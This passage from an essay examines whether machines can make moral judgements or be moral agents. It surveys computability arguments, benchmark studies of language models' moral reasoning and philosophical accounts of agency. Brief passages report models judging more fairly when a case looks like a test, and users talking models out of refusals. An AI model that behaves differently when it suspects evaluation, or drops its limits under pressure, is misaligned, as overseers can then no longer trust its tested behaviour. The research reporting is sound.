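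Graff thinks moral machines may still be suitable where designers can list nearly all the relevant facts and state exactly how each one counts. This is more likely in public decisions, where officials should not favour people they know, than in private ones. Graff's example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees.

In a contrasting example, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, mostly because of innocent administrative errors. Some politicians and journalists partly blamed a reliance on checklists and algorithms that left officials too little freedom to consider individual cases.

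The bed case falls somewhere between these examples. A formula is well suited to comparing two patients' chances of survival, and a designer could add a box to tick for patients who refuse ventilation. Somebody would still have to decide whether a frightened remark to a nurse counted as a refusal.

### Limits on what anyone can compute

Other critics appeal to mathematics. Stenseke illustrates the problem of computational complexity with a salad bar. If some ingredients taste good alone but terrible together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads with n ingredients, or more than a billion with 30.

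A hospital deciding which of many patients to admit could face the same difficulty if the benefit to each patient depended on who else was admitted, for example because of infections or shared staff. The following table shows how long checking every combination would take at a billion per second.

| Number of patients | Time to check every combination |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 second |
| 50 | About 13 days |
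| 60 | About 37 years |
| 100 | About 40 trillion years |

Stenseke surveys many problems that no known method solves quickly in every case, although clever methods can often avoid checking every possibility. They include predicting the consequences of a plan under uncertainty and finding the best outcome when several people are responding to one another. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every instance, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers should aim for the best decisions they can get with limited time and information.

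That conclusion is sound, but it applies to people too, since no doctor can compare a billion combinations of patients. Stenseke suggests that human morality is subject to similar limits, and that a moral theory meant to guide action should not demand calculations that nobody can carry out. Utilitarians who use their principle only as a standard for judging actions, not as a method for making decisions, already accept something like this. The limits also matter little when there are few options, as in the choice between Mr Hale and Ms Ortiz, which is hard for other reasons.

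*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) relies on a different result, the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti imagines a military drone that is about to strike an enemy base when civilians gather beside it. The drone has to reconsider, but it might go on calculating without end and strike because it never reached a new decision. Passamonti argues that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, and that nobody can guarantee this of a machine that has learned its moral principles from data.

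Turing's theorem does not support Passamonti's argument. It rules out a single method for determining whether any given program will stop, but engineers can prove that many particular programs do. They can also add a timer, so that the drone aborts the strike if it has not reached a decision within two seconds. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of steps for each piece of its output, and developers can limit how many pieces it produces. None of this ensures that the decision will be good, but the argument is about whether the machine will reach one.

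The comparison with people is no stronger. Passamonti says that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to carry on as before, but offers no evidence. People freeze in emergencies, and some put off a decision until they no longer have a choice. If Dr Lind hesitated so long that both patients died, nobody would conclude that Dr Lind had never been a moral agent.

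## How well language models judge moral cases

No general argument rules out good moral judgement in a machine, so the question is how well actual systems do. Recent tests mostly use language models, and the results depend heavily on which ability they measure. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger ones, so some of the weaknesses these tests found may have shrunk.

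### How good the answers look

People tend to rate language models' moral answers highly, as Aharoni and colleagues found with GPT-4 in 2024. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Danica Dillion and colleagues that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

*A moral Turing test* describes an experiment in which participants often struggled to tell moral justifications written by GPT-3.5, an older model, from human ones. They agreed more with justifications they believed to be human, regardless of who had actually written them. In complex scenarios they tended to prefer the model's judgements, mostly without realising that a model had made them.

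Readers can also judge an answer only by what it contains. Someone who did not know that Mr Hale had refused ventilation might give top marks to a fluent argument that he should get the bed.

### Listing the relevant considerations

One way round this problem is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

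The project recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 marking criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In the bed case, "considers whether each patient accepts the treatment" might have a weight of +3, and "recommends ventilating a patient who has refused" a weight of −3. The language model GPT-OSS-120B then marks each answer against the criteria.

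Chiu and colleagues concluded that even leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, fell short in moral reasoning. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics and coding predicted how well it reasoned about moral cases. Zhu and Lazar had the same judge mark 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas, and the scores ranged from 63 to 75 out of 100.

Zhu and Lazar reject the pessimistic conclusion. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer should mention, whereas the models had to write a single answer, and even a good answer leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had seven models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used GPT-OSS-120B to check how much of the philosophers' content appeared in them.

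| Model | Philosophers' content captured when the model wrote criteria | Score when the model wrote an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers. But the small models did nearly as well. Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 3 billion numerical settings and can run on a phone, captured 81.2%, and Mistral 7B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the task is too easy, because a stock item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" would match something in almost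 any expert's list. A researcher could check this by comparing a model's criteria for one dilemma with the philosophers' criteria for another. If the scores stayed high, the models would be getting credit for stock items.

The judge is another weak point. When Chiu and colleagues compared its marking with that of human experts, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) was about 76 for the group of answers it handled worst. Zhu and Lazar also used it for a different task, recognising the same moral point in two lists of criteria, where it could more easily count points as the same when they are only similar.

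Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. The benchmark's own instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria they judged to break this rule, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. However, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, then scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. The rewritten criteria may be fairer, but they hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

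The models also listed many points that the philosophers had missed, 2.26 times as many as the philosophers listed that the models had missed. About four-fifths of this surplus concerned practical wisdom, framing or uncertainty, and much of it reads like advice on writing a balanced essay, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models, 917 to 878.

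Still, Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 70 does not show that a model reasons badly. Chiu and colleagues report a small comparison with people, although Zhu and Lazar complain that nobody knows what a person would score. Experts wrote about 500 words of what they considered high-quality reasoning for each of 30 dilemmas. One group averaged 0.53, and another, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100, but their printed formula appears to give scores from −1 to 1, so 0.53 could mean either 53 or about 77 out of 100. On either reading, the experts scored well below the maximum, and the models' scores look respectable.

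### Noticing what matters in a longer story

Listing the considerations in a moral case is easier when the irrelevant details have already been removed. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps. They compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with members of the public, first on 12 published dilemmas. In one, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for either a child or an elderly person, and almost every word of the text bears on the choice.

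About 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They judged which answer was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and recognising what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these five criteria. GPT-4o, the most consistent model, did better than the public on four.

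For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that left out morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The statistical estimates imply that people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. GPT-4o lost its advantage over the public but did not do significantly worse. Models held up better on the later steps of giving reasons and drawing a conclusion.

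The results for identifying missing information also changed. Four models did this better than the public on the published dilemmas, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on the new ones. The instructions asked every model directly what else it would want to know. Answering that question is easier than doing what Dr Lind failed to do, which was to ask about Mr Hale's wishes when nobody had raised the subject.

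The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first attempt. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, which did no better than the public's. Perhaps philosophical training does not help with such cases, or perhaps ordinary readers cannot recognise better moral reasoning, in which case their preferences are also weak evidence about the models.

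Real situations are messier than written scenarios. In EgoNormia, a 2025 test that Zhu and Lazar mention, leading models did far worse than humans at working out from first-person video what social norms required.

### Changes that should not matter

A language model can give different verdicts on the same moral case when asked repeatedly, and two models from the same company can differ from each other. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o, given the trolley problem 1,000 times, recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%. Most of the remaining answers avoided a clear verdict. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

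Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. A second study, with 474 participants, confirmed this and found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether Dr Lind should follow the ranking and when asked whether Dr Lind should depart from it. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, an online forum.

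To trace these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The biases probably come from that training, so developers may be able to reduce them. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models chose more altruistically than people did.

Irrelevant emotional material can also affect models' verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short passages before moral questions. The passages were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run accident. On these questions, unpleasant passages reduced Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by about 30 percentage points.

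Most of that drop had little to do with emotion. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the four models, so the rest must come from adding a passage at all. Emotion had a much larger effect in another test, where Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant passages raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

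Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made some of them worse. Shaw and colleagues tested mostly small models, though, and the effects were smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest. They do not know whether their results would hold for more powerful systems.

Larger models are still sensitive to other changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judge 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The table shows how often their verdicts changed.

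| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one of three runs differed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark hinting at who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The explanation had to come before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved from the user's message to the developer's | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all, only the story | 55.0% |

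Trivial edits had no more effect than asking again. The 24.3% figure for point of view is more worrying, but the retellings also dropped the forum's slang, and the researchers adapted the instructions to fit each version. Changing the instructions alone can change more than a fifth of verdicts, so some of the 24.3% may be due to that. The last figure is also uncertain, because another language model had to infer a verdict from each free-form reply. Two people doing the same task agreed on the category only 66% of the time.

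Changing a single sentence can alter the models' verdicts, and in one case a man's defence of himself counted against him. He questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious, and ends his account by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left his actions unchanged, three of the four blamed him.

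Verdicts that blamed only the other party rarely changed, while verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed about half the time. So the instability is mostly in hard cases, where reasonable people might also waver. Four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the format of the task changed. People are sensitive to framing too, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not try the same edits on people, so their figures cannot show whether people or models are steadier.

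Another test of stability is whether models change their answers under social pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument for it. On factual questions, the models moved towards the right answer more often than away from it. On moral questions, they gave up answers that matched the benchmark's labels 37.1% of the time and answers that did not match 36.8% of the time. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

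The data do not support that conclusion well. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. If a model's own views bear no relation to the labels, we have no reason to expect it to resist pressure only when that pressure goes against the labels. The differences between models are more useful. Under pressure, GPT-4o abandoned an answer that matched the label 13.1% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 68.2% of the time.

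### Whether the reasons fit the choice

A model can give impressive reasons that do not support its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. They used a language model to assign each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

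Eighty-six percent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, paired high-stage reasons with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance.

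The evidence that language models' choices are decoupled from their moral reasoning is weak, though the suspicion is reasonable. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In one of the six dilemmas, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. A person at any stage can defend either stealing it or refusing to, so a choice that looks "lower-stage" may fit a high-stage reason. A model that argued that life matters more than property and then told Heinz not to steal would be better evidence of a mismatch.

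Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied a situation closer to the bed case. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use that may have contributed to the illness. They asked 12 models questions from an earlier study of people, and ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of patients' responsibility for their harmful habits, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but they differed on who should receive a kidney. Among the human participants, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the harmful habit. Reasoning models did so 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Most models nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random.

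The models were acting on their stated reasons here. They also rated it unfair to allocate the kidney according to past behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale where people averaged 3.9. When reasoning models judged a patient highly responsible and still chose at random, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues therefore describe the models as consistent but committed to a different norm. Many doctors would share that norm, and there is no consensus that patients should lose priority because of how they have lived.

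The study also comes close to the substitution test that Haas and colleagues proposed for moral competence. Models assigned much less responsibility when the patient had no way of knowing the health risks, as the knowledge condition for blame suggests, while people's ratings hardly changed. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" did not alter the models' preference for it. On this narrow question, most models responded to a morally relevant fact better than people did and were unaffected by an irrelevant change in wording.

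### From answers to actions

All these results concern what models write about cases. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated values differed from their choices in scenarios, and even those choices had no real consequences. The experiment with the mice suggested that people also behave differently when a choice is real. A model that recommends respecting Mr Hale's refusal might still overlook it while managing a hundred beds and trying to meet a survival-rate target.

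Models may also behave differently in tests because, as of 2026, they often classify a prompt as a probable test. Moral dilemmas are easy to recognise, since real users seldom describe a runaway train and ask for a yes or no. If a model judges more carefully when it classifies a case as a test, its scores will overstate how well it judges in real settings such as a hospital ward. To show that this happens, a researcher would need to compare a model's decisions in cases it classified as real with its decisions in similar cases it classified as tests.

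Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, offer indirect evidence. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas in two versions. One stated the gender and ethnicity of the person concerned outright, as a typical fairness test does. The other made the model work them out from a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and B have the same gender". Learning the person's identity from the puzzle turned models against that person's interests 4.4 percentage points more often than when the text stated it, but in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often.

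Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", because the models were fairer when the case looked like a fairness test. The change persisted when they counted only the puzzles that the models had solved. They argue that a distraction would have affected decisions for and against the person equally. That is not certain, because a distraction can push decisions in one direction. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, an extra passage made small models choose the wrong action more often. Shafiei and colleagues also did not measure whether any model suspected a test. Leading models changed least, and three models, including GPT-4o, changed in the opposite direction.

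A more direct test would give a model the job itself, such as managing admissions for a week in a realistic simulation. Researchers would look at whom it admitted and what questions it asked, instead of having it describe what a good doctor would do.

### Which standards the models meet

Models do not reliably give the same verdicts as people. Zhu and Lazar cite research from 2025 in which a model's moral ratings correlated closely with human ratings but differed from them in consistent ways. A model that rated every act two points worse than people did would correlate perfectly with them while disagreeing about every act. The kidney study found a large disagreement of this kind about what to do, even though the models and human participants agreed about who was responsible.

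Models often give reasons that people accept. They also usually know which considerations bear on a dilemma, although the rubric studies cannot show how much better large models are at this than small ones. The evidence on noticing is mixed and comes from old models. Weighing considerations is the least consistent ability, at least in close cases, where the layout of a question can determine the answer. None of these studies separately tests whether models can recognise that a rule does not apply.

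Models have shown moral competence only in some respects. A model that considers what a patient could have known, but changes its judgement when its instructions move from one message to another, is responding to both relevant and irrelevant features. It also falls short of reasonableness because it treats like cases differently. These experiments were not designed to test whether any model understands why an act is right.

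Newer systems may be steadier. In some model families, larger models were less sensitive to irrelevant passages, and leading models changed least in the puzzle experiment. But extended reasoning did not bring models closer to people on who should get the kidney, and there is no obvious reason to want it to. Dr Lind could use a current model to list things to check before filling the bed, and the list would probably include what each patient wants. The evidence gives much less support for letting the model choose the patient.

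## Whether an AI system can be a moral agent

A moral agent in the full sense has obligations, can answer for what it does and can deserve blame. An AI system could judge every case correctly and still not be a moral agent. A medical textbook may contain the right advice about who should get the bed, but it has no obligation to Ms Ortiz's family, and they could not sensibly blame it.

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. In one of Semler's examples, Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Nobody has done anything wrong if Tommy is a gust of wind, but if he is an adult human, he may have acted wrongly and may be to blame. A four-year-old who hits his sister may be an agent only of the first kind, since he does something wrong but hardly deserves the blame an adult would.

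### A lower bar for machines

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed undemanding criteria for moral agency. According to Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, Floridi and Sanders require an artificial agent to be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change how it behaves based on experience). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind.

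Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A doctor who sees only that the hospital's rankings improve from month to month may count the system as adaptable, while an engineer who can see the fixed procedure behind each improvement may not.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm, and responsible only if it also had the right mental states. The ranking system could therefore be accountable for putting Mr Hale first without being to blame. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. She adds that tornadoes also operate without human help, so this kind of independence is not evidence of agency.

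Floridi and Sanders can exclude a tornado from the moral agents because it does not learn. They can also say that their notion is useful, because after a death a hospital needs to find the faulty component and repair it or switch it off without first settling whether it has a mind. But the hospital could do this equally well if it called the component the "source of the harm". Calling the software a moral agent adds nothing to the investigation and may lead the family to think that somebody has been found to blame.

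Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop asking whether artificial systems are moral agents and ask instead how people should treat them. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because people ask about agency for practical reasons. If a system is not a moral agent, somebody else must take responsibility for what it does. If it is one, suing or imprisoning it might make sense. Behdadi and Munthe could reasonably answer that we should ask directly whether suing or imprisoning it makes sense, but the answer still depends on what the system is like. For example, Véliz points out that locking up a robot would punish it only if it valued its freedom.

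### Feeling and moral understanding

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, break promises and apologise without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks AI systems resemble them in some respects. In outline, her argument is:

1. Only a being that knows what pleasure and pain are like can understand what it is to benefit or hurt someone.
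2. A being without that understanding cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.
3. AI systems feel nothing.
4. So AI systems are not moral agents.

Suppose you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. She allows that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. If she is right, a machine would have to be conscious to be what Moor called an explicit ethical agent, one that acts from ethics.

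In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the first two steps. For Semler, a moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. Semler argues that none of the four main capacities this requires depends on having experiences.

The first capacity is intentional action, which requires beliefs and desires. A woman flying to Zurich packs her passport because she believes Switzerland is a country, but believing that doesn't feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts. A being that had never felt pain could still know how it affects people, that they want to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong. Moral agents must also respond to moral reasons, which means noticing relevant facts, counting them for or against an action and changing their behaviour accordingly. Finally, they need moral understanding, for which Semler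 uses Hills's list of six abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a similar case.

Semler also points out that someone can understand the moral importance of something without having experienced it. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet many people understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

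Véliz can reply that all these people have felt something, and that a little experience of pain lets them understand the rest. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that a being could have one without the other is partly speculative. But a defender of Véliz has to explain why a little first-hand pain would make such a difference. Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone, knows that it acted wrongly, can explain why and offers compensation. It is hard to see why its inability to feel the victim's pain should excuse it.

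The dispute about motivation is harder to settle. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act, and that moral action depends on sentiment. Semler answers that people do not always act for the sake of a pleasant feeling, and that an unfeeling agent could still want others' lives to go well. They differ mainly on whether such a "desire" would amount to caring about anyone, or only to pursuing a goal that somebody had set.

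Semler seems to have the better case about understanding, since a doctor can take proper account of Mr Hale's dread of the ventilator without having felt it. Feeling may matter more for blame. If we blame people partly to make them feel the weight of what they did, blaming a zombie would be futile. Semler accepts that philosophers who base their theory of responsibility on emotions will not be persuaded.

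Véliz also worries that people who design and use harmful algorithms will escape blame if it falls on the algorithms instead. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a system responsible, but it is not evidence that no system could be responsible.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues offer a second argument against autonomous weapons, which does not rely on the claim that morality cannot be codified. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they wanted an objection that would not depend on the shortcomings of particular machines. They argue that even a weapon that always chose legitimate targets would not choose them for the right reasons. In their view, acting for a reason involves something like believing that a fact counts in favour of the act, or being struck by that fact, and a machine has no such attitudes.

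Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and enlists in a just war for the chance to kill its members. He follows every rule of war, but most of us would think it wrong to send him. A soldier who feels nothing about killing is disturbing for a similar reason. Purves and colleagues do not think this settles the matter, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice.

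The racist soldier is a poor comparison, however, because he acts for a bad reason, while the machine acts for no reason at all. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that real soldiers do not always have good motives, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for the right one. A machine could also be preferable on a hospital ward if some doctors favoured patients they liked. But this argument supports using the machine without showing that it is a moral agent, since a landmine also has no bad motives.

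Anyone who argues that a machine could be a moral agent must hold that machines can take facts as reasons. In a January 2025 thesis, Semler argues that this is possible in principle, but concludes that existing systems, including language models, do not act intentionally because they have no mental states on either of two leading theories. One theory attributes beliefs to anything that behaves in a suitably rational pattern, and the other requires internal states that represent the world. Semler also found that these systems had only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. Stronger models have appeared since, so this assessment could change.

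Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That is no longer true of outward behaviour, since a user can now give a language model an argument and get a different answer. It is less clear whether the answer changes because the argument is good. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, models often abandoned moral answers when told only that experts disagreed.

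Another test is how a machine responds to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so useful ones would need to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. If a robot corrected itself when blamed, the blame would serve part of its purpose. But a dog can also learn from a scolding, and few people think it deserves the scolding in the way a person might.

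### Lines that a system will not cross

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot be agents at all, whether or not they are conscious. On this account, an agent must treat some limits as non-negotiable and be able to stop when it is about to cross one, whatever it would gain by continuing. For example, a pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict one another, while an autopilot keeps calculating from them.

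According to Sarma, training on human feedback rules out both abilities because it reduces accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else to a single reward score. In Sarma's example, accuracy contributes 100 points and the user's satisfaction contributes 10, but the system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so earns 101 points of satisfaction. Training it to refuse harmful requests only makes refusing score higher, and a cleverly worded request can make complying score higher still. The principles used in constitutional AI become part of the same score, and an external filter controls the system without making it an agent.

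This does not follow from the arithmetic. If satisfaction can never contribute more than 10 points, no amount of it will compensate for losing 100. Any consistent ranking of a finite number of options can be expressed as a single score, including one that puts every permitted option above every forbidden one. Sarma dismisses very large penalties because the system would still be maximising rather than treating the act as impermissible. That is a different objection from saying that the system would trade its limits away.

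The argument also relies on too quick an inference from how a model is trained to what it does afterwards. Rewards adjust a language model's settings during training, but the model does not normally calculate rewards when it later answers a question, and its settings could include a firm disposition to stop. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who keep promises even at great personal sacrifice. Sarma would say that people, unlike models, have some control outside any process of maximising, but that is the point in dispute.

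Sarma's case also has difficulty accounting for people, since a strict utilitarian will trade any consideration for enough happiness, and we still hold utilitarians responsible for what they do. Perhaps they are able to respect an absolute limit and choose not to. The part of Sarma's case that holds up is its warning. Users do talk models out of their refusals, so a hospital should not assume that a model that has refused a request once will keep refusing under pressure.

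### A life and values of one's own

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) starts from the experience of having to make a moral decision. In the paper's example, Adam's father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, he will probably live another decade in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its suggestion and sleeps well.

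Most people would think Adam had hardly faced the decision, although nobody would object if he had used an app to calculate his mortgage payments. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. If the choice turns out badly, any remorse will be Adam's, and he cannot pass it on to the app.

Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. Words that would be trite from a stranger may mean something to Adam when they come from someone who has sat with a dying parent. A machine has no life that could give its words this force, and no face or voice to show that it means them.

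This claim about authority seems overstated, because people also learn from anonymous letters and from novels whose authors they know nothing about. Authority also has little to do with whether something is an agent. A sheltered eighteen-year-old may have no authority on dying parents but can certainly be to blame for neglecting one.

Sparrow thinks we could regard a machine as a moral agent only if we could make sense of guilt ruining its life, or of forgiveness changing it. In his view, no output could convince us of this, because we would always doubt that it reflected an inner state. This doubt is stronger for language models, which have trained on many human apologies and can write a moving one on request. But doubting that a machine feels remorse does not show that machines are incapable of it.

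In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must have intentional states (such as beliefs and aims), respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous, but need not live a human life or be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that we competently recognise moral agents without knowing which beings are conscious, so consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that consciousness could be a condition even if it is hard to check, just as people traded gold for centuries without knowing its chemistry. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, for whom there may be no definite fact about consciousness.

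On this account, it is hard for a machine to meet two of the conditions at once. Designers can build a system that responds to moral reasons. But if it only repeats their moral conclusions, it is deferring to them, like the shopkeeper who gives correct change because somebody told him to, and it is not responsible for the result. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising solution is to let artificial organisms evolve, as humans did, so that their values are their own.

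Parents also deliberately shape their children's values, yet we hold the children responsible once they grow up. Gudmunsen accepts that some kinds of design might leave a system autonomous. Language models are a difficult case because developers reward the moral responses they want without writing each one.

### A psychopath, a toddler and an unfeeling judge

Three test cases show more clearly how the accounts differ. Psychopaths are often intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they show little remorse or sympathy. A toddler has strong feelings but very little grasp of morality. The third case is an AI system that reliably reaches good moral verdicts but feels nothing.

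| Is it a moral agent? | Psychopath | Toddler | Reliable system without feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can also adapt |
| Véliz | Not fully | No | No |
| Semler | Possibly | No | Only if it acts for moral reasons and understands them |

Véliz argues that psychopaths show that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. Because they can feel pleasure and pain, she treats these feelings as necessary but not sufficient, and suggests that emotions such as guilt may also be necessary. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality but not care about it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. Or they may be poor at governing their own conduct, which would impair their response to reasons regardless of what they felt. Both philosophers can explain the case, so it does not favour either view.

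Semler counts toddlers as agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. As they grow up, the main change is in their ability to recognise reasons and act on them, which suggests that this ability is much of what makes someone responsible. Floridi and Sanders can count toddlers as moral agents only because moral agency, as they define it, does not imply blame.

Neither Véliz nor Semler would count the system in the third case as a moral agent just because its verdicts were reliable, since it could produce them by copying. But if it asked Mr Hale what he wanted, changed the ranking because of his answer, could explain why the answer mattered and later recognised its own mistakes, it would make sense to say that it ought not to have overlooked a refusal. It is more doubtful that the system could deserve resentment or punishment. Feeling may therefore be necessary for deserving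 some kinds of blame but not for having obligations.

### Whether anyone should build them

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents "do not withstand closer inspection", and that engineers should concentrate on making machines safe. Formosa and Ryan have replied to several of their arguments.

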